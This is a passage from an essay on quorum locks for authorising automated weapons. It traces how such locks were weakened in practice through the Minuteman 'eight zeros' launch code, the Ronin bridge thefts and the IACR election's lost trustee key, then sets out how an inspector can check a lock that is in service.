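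Most of the replies to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) approved of the result, but several worried about the council's power. One pointed out that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen funds. Another complained that the council had no published criteria for an emergency and that the action was safe only because its members meant well. The constitution requires a "true security emergency" and a report afterwards, but the council writes the report. The nine-signature rule matters more, because nine members must still sign even if the council avoids the delay by falsely declaring an emergency.

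A weapons lock has to catch a false declaration of invasion while the drones are still flying, because a report after a coup comes too late to stop it. The lock can notify every keyholder as soon as someone declares an invasion, attach the radar data and let a halt quorum cancel the declaration. The declaration can also lapse after an hour or two unless the full quorum confirms it.

Limiting what an emergency declaration unlocks helps even more, as it does with a fallback quorum. For example, a declaration could unlock only drones restricted to attacking military vehicles within 20 kilometres of the border. This works only if the limit is built into the drones and changing it takes the highest quorum. Otherwise, the plotters can declare an emergency and then widen the area.

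## How quorum locks are weakened after they are built

People keep changing a quorum lock for as long as they use it. They set a code to something everyone knows, leave a temporary permission in place, or lower k after an embarrassing failure. The official rule may stay the same, so an outsider who reads it will think the lock is stronger than it is.

### Eight zeros on the Minuteman panel

In January 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, asked Robert McNamara about the locks on those missiles. McNamara, who was defense secretary when the force grew to 1,000 missiles, said he had personally made sure the locks were installed and considered them essential. Blair (2004) recounts in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that he then told McNamara the locks were there but everyone knew the combination, and McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

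Each underground launch centre had a panel with eight numbered wheels. The missiles could not be launched unless the panel had first sent them the right eight digits. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command had set the code to 00000000, and crews had to check, as part of the launch checklist, that nobody had accidentally dialled in anything else. He says Strategic Air Command worried much less about an unauthorised launch than that the lock might delay a wartime order.

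This was a code lock rather than a k-of-n lock, because one secret opened it, but it was meant to work alongside a kind of quorum. Two officers in a launch centre had to turn their keys together, and normally a second crew in another centre had to do the same. The code was supposed to make approval from above necessary as well. Once every crew knew the code, the crews could launch by agreement among themselves, without that approval.

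The Air Force denied this when the House Armed Services Committee asked about press reports of the zeros. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply: "A code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. In a further excerpt on the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force says that a missile must first be unlocked and then commanded to launch from two separate centres, using codes that the centres do not store.

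Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's manuals. In the 1973 edition, the normal setting of the code wheels is 00000000, and the launch checklist includes a step for flipping the enabling switch but none for entering a code. The 1978 edition adds a step for entering the code, and Blair says it is the first in a series going back to 1962 to mention unlock codes. He also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 on "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centres and fitting a new panel. From then on, the code arrived with the launch order.

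That history is hard to reconcile with the denial, because a code could not have been removed from the launch centres unless it had been there. The Air Force's statement might be literally true if the Air Force regards eight zeros as the panel's resting position rather than a code. Even so, the crews needed nothing from outside to launch. The Air Force's description of codes held elsewhere fits the system after 1977.

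The motive is less certain than the setting, because Blair was a junior officer in the early 1970s and had no part in the original decision. A contributor to a cryptography mailing-list thread, *When your security is too secure*, adds the political explanation that senior generals disliked President Kennedy and took his order for locks as a sign that he distrusted the military. Both motives could have influenced the decision.

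Nobody is known to have exploited the zeros. They were replaced in 1977 because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money on crews. Its Rivet Save programme cut the number of crews by a third and shortened each alert from 36 hours to 24, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. In return, one of the two officers could sleep during the shift. Blair says crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons. But once the Air Force allowed it, one officer would officially be alone with the panel, so the code had to work.

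Blair had also campaigned for working locks since leaving the Air Force in 1974, and in 1977 he co-wrote an article about terrorists seizing a launch centre. In his 2004 account, the article came out right before the change, but the official history he later found attributes the change to the sleeping officer. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times article *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers* reported that crews had to dial a 16-digit code that only the president or a successor held.

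### Ronin's fifth signature

The Ronin bridge carried money between the Ethereum blockchain and the network used by the online game Axie Infinity. Unlike the Minuteman panel, it had a true quorum lock. Nine computers called validators each held a key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, explained in Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) that it had chosen five because some validators fell behind the network or got stuck. A higher quorum would have delayed withdrawals.

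Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. In November 2021 it was struggling to handle a surge in users, so it asked Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator, to help handle free transactions. Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

Sky Mavis could now produce all five required signatures, although the rule was still 5 of 9 and there were still nine validators. On 23 March 2022, attackers who had broken into the company used its four keys, and the leftover permission for the fifth signature, to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. Behnke (2024), in *Explained*, puts the loss at $624 million. The FBI blamed a North Korean group.

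In the nine-keyholder example, putting a fifth key under the same control raises the capture rate from one in 88 illegitimate orders to one in 20, because the other four keyholders then add no protection.

Sky Mavis did not notice the theft for six days. It found out only when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether, and it admitted in Ronin's *Back to Building* that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

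The company immediately raised the quorum to 8 of 9 and closed the bridge. It planned to expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100. It blamed the theft on the small number of validators. That explanation is only partly convincing, because if somebody had revoked the old permission, the attackers would have had only four of the five signatures they needed.

Requiring eight of nine validators also brought back the original problem, because any two lagging validators could now stop withdrawals. In the running example, an 8-of-9 quorum of independent keyholders blocks 22.5% of legitimate orders. This mattered little at first because the bridge stayed closed until late June. The closure that followed the theft blocked every legitimate withdrawal for three months.

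By August 2024 the bridge had 22 operators, and a withdrawal needed approval from at least 70% of them, or 16, according to the security firm Three Sigma. On 6 August the team installed new software that calculated the required vote as a share of the operators' total voting weight. The team ran only one of the two setup steps and missed the one that recorded this total. The software treated the missing total as zero, and 70% of zero is zero, so the bridge stopped requiring any operator's approval.

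Forty-eight minutes later, an automated trading program took about $12 million. Its owners returned the money and received a $500,000 reward. Nobody had audited the new software. The loss stayed small partly because, as Behnke notes, the bridge capped the size of a single withdrawal. The cap still worked because it did not depend on k. A weapons lock could have similar limits, such as a maximum number of drones that one order can release, regardless of how many approvals the order appears to have.

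### Two of three at the cryptologists' association

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) may have made the opposite mistake. Its 2025 election used a system that encrypted the votes and split the decryption key among three trustees, all of whom had to take part. According to the association's announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reposted in the mailing-list thread mentioned above, it required this so that no two trustees could collude to fix the result or read individual votes.

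In November, after a month of voting for seven positions, one trustee turned out to have permanently lost his key. The votes were intact, but nobody could count them. The association started a new election with a 2-of-3 rule and introduced a written procedure for looking after keys. The trustee who lost his key resigned as trustee. heise online's *WTF* described the new rule as a slight weakening of the system.

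The values from the nine-keyholder example (q1 = 0.10, q2 = 0.05) show roughly how slight it was. Here a legitimate order is one to count the votes properly, and an illegitimate order is an attempt to rig the result or read the votes.

| Rule | Legitimate orders blocked | Illegitimate orders passed | Trustees needed to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.0125% | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.73% | 2 |
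| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% | 3 |

Lowering the quorum from 3 of 3 to 2 of 3 cuts blocking by 24.3 percentage points and raises capture by about 0.71 points. The first change is about 34 times the second, so 3 of 3 is better only if the stakes ratio β is above that.

For an academic society, β is probably lower than that. Suppose trustees plot in one election out of a hundred. For β to exceed that value, a successful plot would have to do more than 3,400 times as much harm as a voided election, which requires members to vote again. On these figures the change was a correction, but it would seriously weaken a lock on weapons with β = 100, raising the total cost from 28 to 75.

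Still, the association gave up the property it had set out to guarantee. A reader of Schneier's blog asked whether any two trustees could now collude, and they can. Another reader proposed 3 of 5 instead. In the example, that is better than 2 of 3 on both counts, and it would still take three trustees to collude. It needs two more trustees, which an association with thousands of members could surely find.

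The new key-handling procedure complicates the case for lowering k. If it works, trustees will lose fewer keys. With q1 at 0.01, a 3-of-3 rule blocks only 3% of counts, and it beats a 2-of-3 rule when β is above about 4. An organisation that fixes the cause of a failure and lowers k at the same time may be weakening the lock to gain protection that the fix already provides. It would be better to fix the cause, run drills and then decide about k.

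### Fear of subordinates and the single keyholder

In the United States, fear of unauthorised use has pushed nuclear command the other way and helped to leave the decision with one person.

President Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later called Truman's role "one of noninterference". On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote back that dropping it on Japan would need the president's express authority.

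In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defense secretary wanted the armed forces to have custody of U.S. atomic bombs. President Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. In September, the National Security Council made it formal policy that only the president could decide to use nuclear weapons.

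Knight-Boyle points out that the main argument for this single-keyholder rule has since changed. Truman feared capture and took control to prevent further use of the bomb. Officials now defend the arrangement mostly because one person can order a response quickly, without others blocking it.

Below the president, controls on nuclear weapons have mostly become stricter. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) describes how fear of a "rogue general" spread in the 1960s, partly because of the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Kennedy administration put coded locks on weapons in NATO commands, screened the people who worked with them and introduced the two-person rule. Later presidents extended these measures and withdrew predelegated authority. But until 1997, according to Knight-Boyle, submarine crews kept some technical ability to launch without contact with the leadership.

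None of this limits the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to order a launch, and that neither can overrule the order. For the decision itself, n = 1 and k = 1. The two protections add up to only 2, so one reckless person can capture the decision and one missing person can block it. Small accidents can come close to blocking it. President Carter's authentication card reportedly went to the dry cleaner's in a suit, and after a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, the FBI had to recover his card from a hospital bin.

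Officials have sometimes tried to add a second key informally. Shortly before President Nixon resigned, his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told the military to inform him or the secretary of state before acting on an emergency order from the president. Kos and Gibbons note that Schlesinger had no legal power to enforce this. The instruction might have stopped a capture, or it might have confused the response to a real attack. In either case, the official value of k would have been a poor predictor of what happened.

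A common objection to formally requiring a second person's approval for nuclear use is that it would take too long. A working group at the think tank CSIS considered involving cabinet members or leaders of Congress, and heard concerns that this could delay the response to an imminent attack and weaken deterrence. The objection is much weaker when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons, because the president would usually have time to consult. A bill reintroduced in the House in 2025 would require Congress to declare war before any such first strike. But the president can still order one alone, and Executive Functions' 2026 commentary *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* raises the concern that only President Trump's own morality and judgement constrain his use of nuclear weapons in Iran.

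A ruler who fears disloyal generals may be tempted to collect all the keys to an automated force. That would be more dangerous than the American nuclear system, because a fully automated fleet has no officers who must refuse an illegal order.

### Why blocking gets fixed and capture does not

Much of the loosening may happen because owners notice when a lock blocks legitimate orders, but see no problem with a lock that is too easy to capture until someone captures it.

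Suppose the nine keyholders in the running example practise every week with a 7-of-9 rule. The lock blocks 5.3% of legitimate orders, so nearly three drills a year fail, and each failure probably leads to a report and awkward questions. If the ministry lowers k to 4, it can expect a failed drill only about once in 300 years, which will reflect very well on the officer who proposed the change.

Lowering k from 7 to 4 improves drill results, but the added risk is invisible. Each illegitimate order now has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing, compared with 1 in 39 million before. If plotters try once a decade, the average wait for a successful capture is 16,000 years. Even if one body holds five keys under a 5-of-9 rule, as at Ronin, the wait is about 200 years, far longer than anyone's career. Yet at β = 10,000, the reduction from 7 to 4 raises the total expected loss from 5.3 to 643, which is much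 worse than having no usable fleet.

Mistakes are subject to the same bias. If Ronin's upgrade had accidentally required 23 approvals from 22 operators, the first customer to ask for a withdrawal would have exposed the error. The upgrade instead required zero approvals, and legitimate withdrawals didn't expose the error because they still went through. So even if people set k too high and too low equally often, they will find and correct the high settings sooner, and the low ones will accumulate.

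American nuclear forces practise the "always" side regularly. Hayes lists simulated Minuteman launches twice a year and annual launch tests from aircraft. The results would show if a crew failed because of a difficult code, but not if a crew was faster because it knew a code it should not have known.

The cases fit this explanation unevenly. Ronin in 2022 fits best. It chose a low quorum because validators lagged, granted an exception under pressure, saw nothing wrong for months, and raised k only after the theft. The cryptologists also lowered k right after a visible failure, though they may have been right to. On Blair's account, Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman code to zeros because it expected the locks to cause delays, before any drill had shown that they did. Ronin's error in 2024 did not come from pressure for speed, so it supports only the point that a quorum set too low gives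 no warning.

A lock can get stronger in peacetime, before any disaster, if its operators gain something from it, or if outsiders go and look and someone with power over the operators acts on what they find. Two cases show this, and neither followed a capture. The Air Force activated the Minuteman code in 1977 because a working lock let it employ fewer people. Kennedy's officials tightened control of weapons in Europe after visitors found the airfield where a lone sentry guarded armed aircraft. The commanders there preferred easy access, but Kennedy had authority over them.

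People also overcorrect. Ronin raised its quorum from 5 of 9 to 8 of 9 within days, and Kos and Gibbons compare the history of American nuclear control to a pendulum, though one that has swung towards stricter control over time. A handful of cases can't show how common any of these patterns is, because thefts and voided elections make the news, while the many locks that people loosened without harm or kept tight for decades rarely do.

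### Checking a lock in service

An inspector should begin with the difference between the official rule and what it would actually take to open the lock today.

| Lock | Official rule | What opening it took in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman before 1977 | A code, plus the launch crews | The launch crews |
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 validators | One company |
| Ronin, 6 August 2024, after the upgrade | 16 of 22 operators | No operator's approval |
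| IACR, November 2025 | 3 of 3 trustees | Impossible, because one key was gone |

The inspector can find the actual k by submitting practice orders with too few approvals. A 5-of-9 lock should stay shut with four valid approvals, one, or none. This test takes minutes and would have caught Ronin's error in 2024. It would not have caught the Minuteman problem, because those missiles did reject every code except all zeros, so the inspector would have had to ask who knew the code. The same question applies to each keyholder's key, including any copies in a safe or on a backup drive.

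Exceptions should have their own list, covering every temporary permission, deputy, fallback and emergency rule, and stating who is responsible for each, when it expires and when it was last used. In March 2022 such a list would have shown a permission that Sky Mavis had not needed since December. Inspectors should also compare the list with the lock's settings, since people who forget to revoke a permission may well have forgotten to write it down. In wartime, a ministry will grant exceptions faster than it can review them, so they should expire automatically.

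The rules may require a two-thirds vote to change k, the number of approvals needed, while in practice three engineers can change it by installing new software. Ronin's quorum fell to zero without the operators voting for that. At the cryptologists' association, k fell as soon as the new election began. A reader of Schneier's blog quoted a bylaw that requires members' prior approval for any substantial change to the voting system, but it is debatable whether dropping a required key counts as one. For weapons, the rule should state in advance that changing k counts as a substantial change. After every software update, someone outside the engineering team should repeat the test that submits too few approvals before the fleet returns to service.

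The inspector should then count keys by who can make them sign, regardless of who is listed as holding them, and work out the smallest number of institutions that could open the lock together and the smallest number that could block it. At Ronin in March 2022, Sky Mavis could open the lock alone, but blocking it took two institutions, because the leftover permission let Sky Mavis sign for Axie DAO but not stop Axie DAO from signing. The count should include suppliers and system administrators as well as the keyholders' employers. The inspector should repeat it after each reorganisation, because a merger of two ministries can double the number of keys one minister controls.

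Finally, the inspector should ask for the results of unannounced drills, because scheduled tests can mislead badly. According to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, the Air Force discovered in 2014 that 34 missile officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams, and it had decertified 92 by the end of the investigation. If keyholders respond much better to announced drills than to surprise ones, only the surprise results are a fair basis for estimating q1.

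Some of the surprise orders should be illegitimate ones that keyholders ought to refuse. Four of these a year would give nine keyholders 36 chances to approve one wrongly. If each keyholder does so 5% of the time, there is an 84% chance of at least one wrong approval within the year. A minister can then compare this measure of capture with the number of failed drills, although it will still miss keyholders who would join a real plot. The drones must be physically unable to respond during these exercises, and a few people outside the quorum must know which orders are tests, so that a practice order doesn't become a false alarm.
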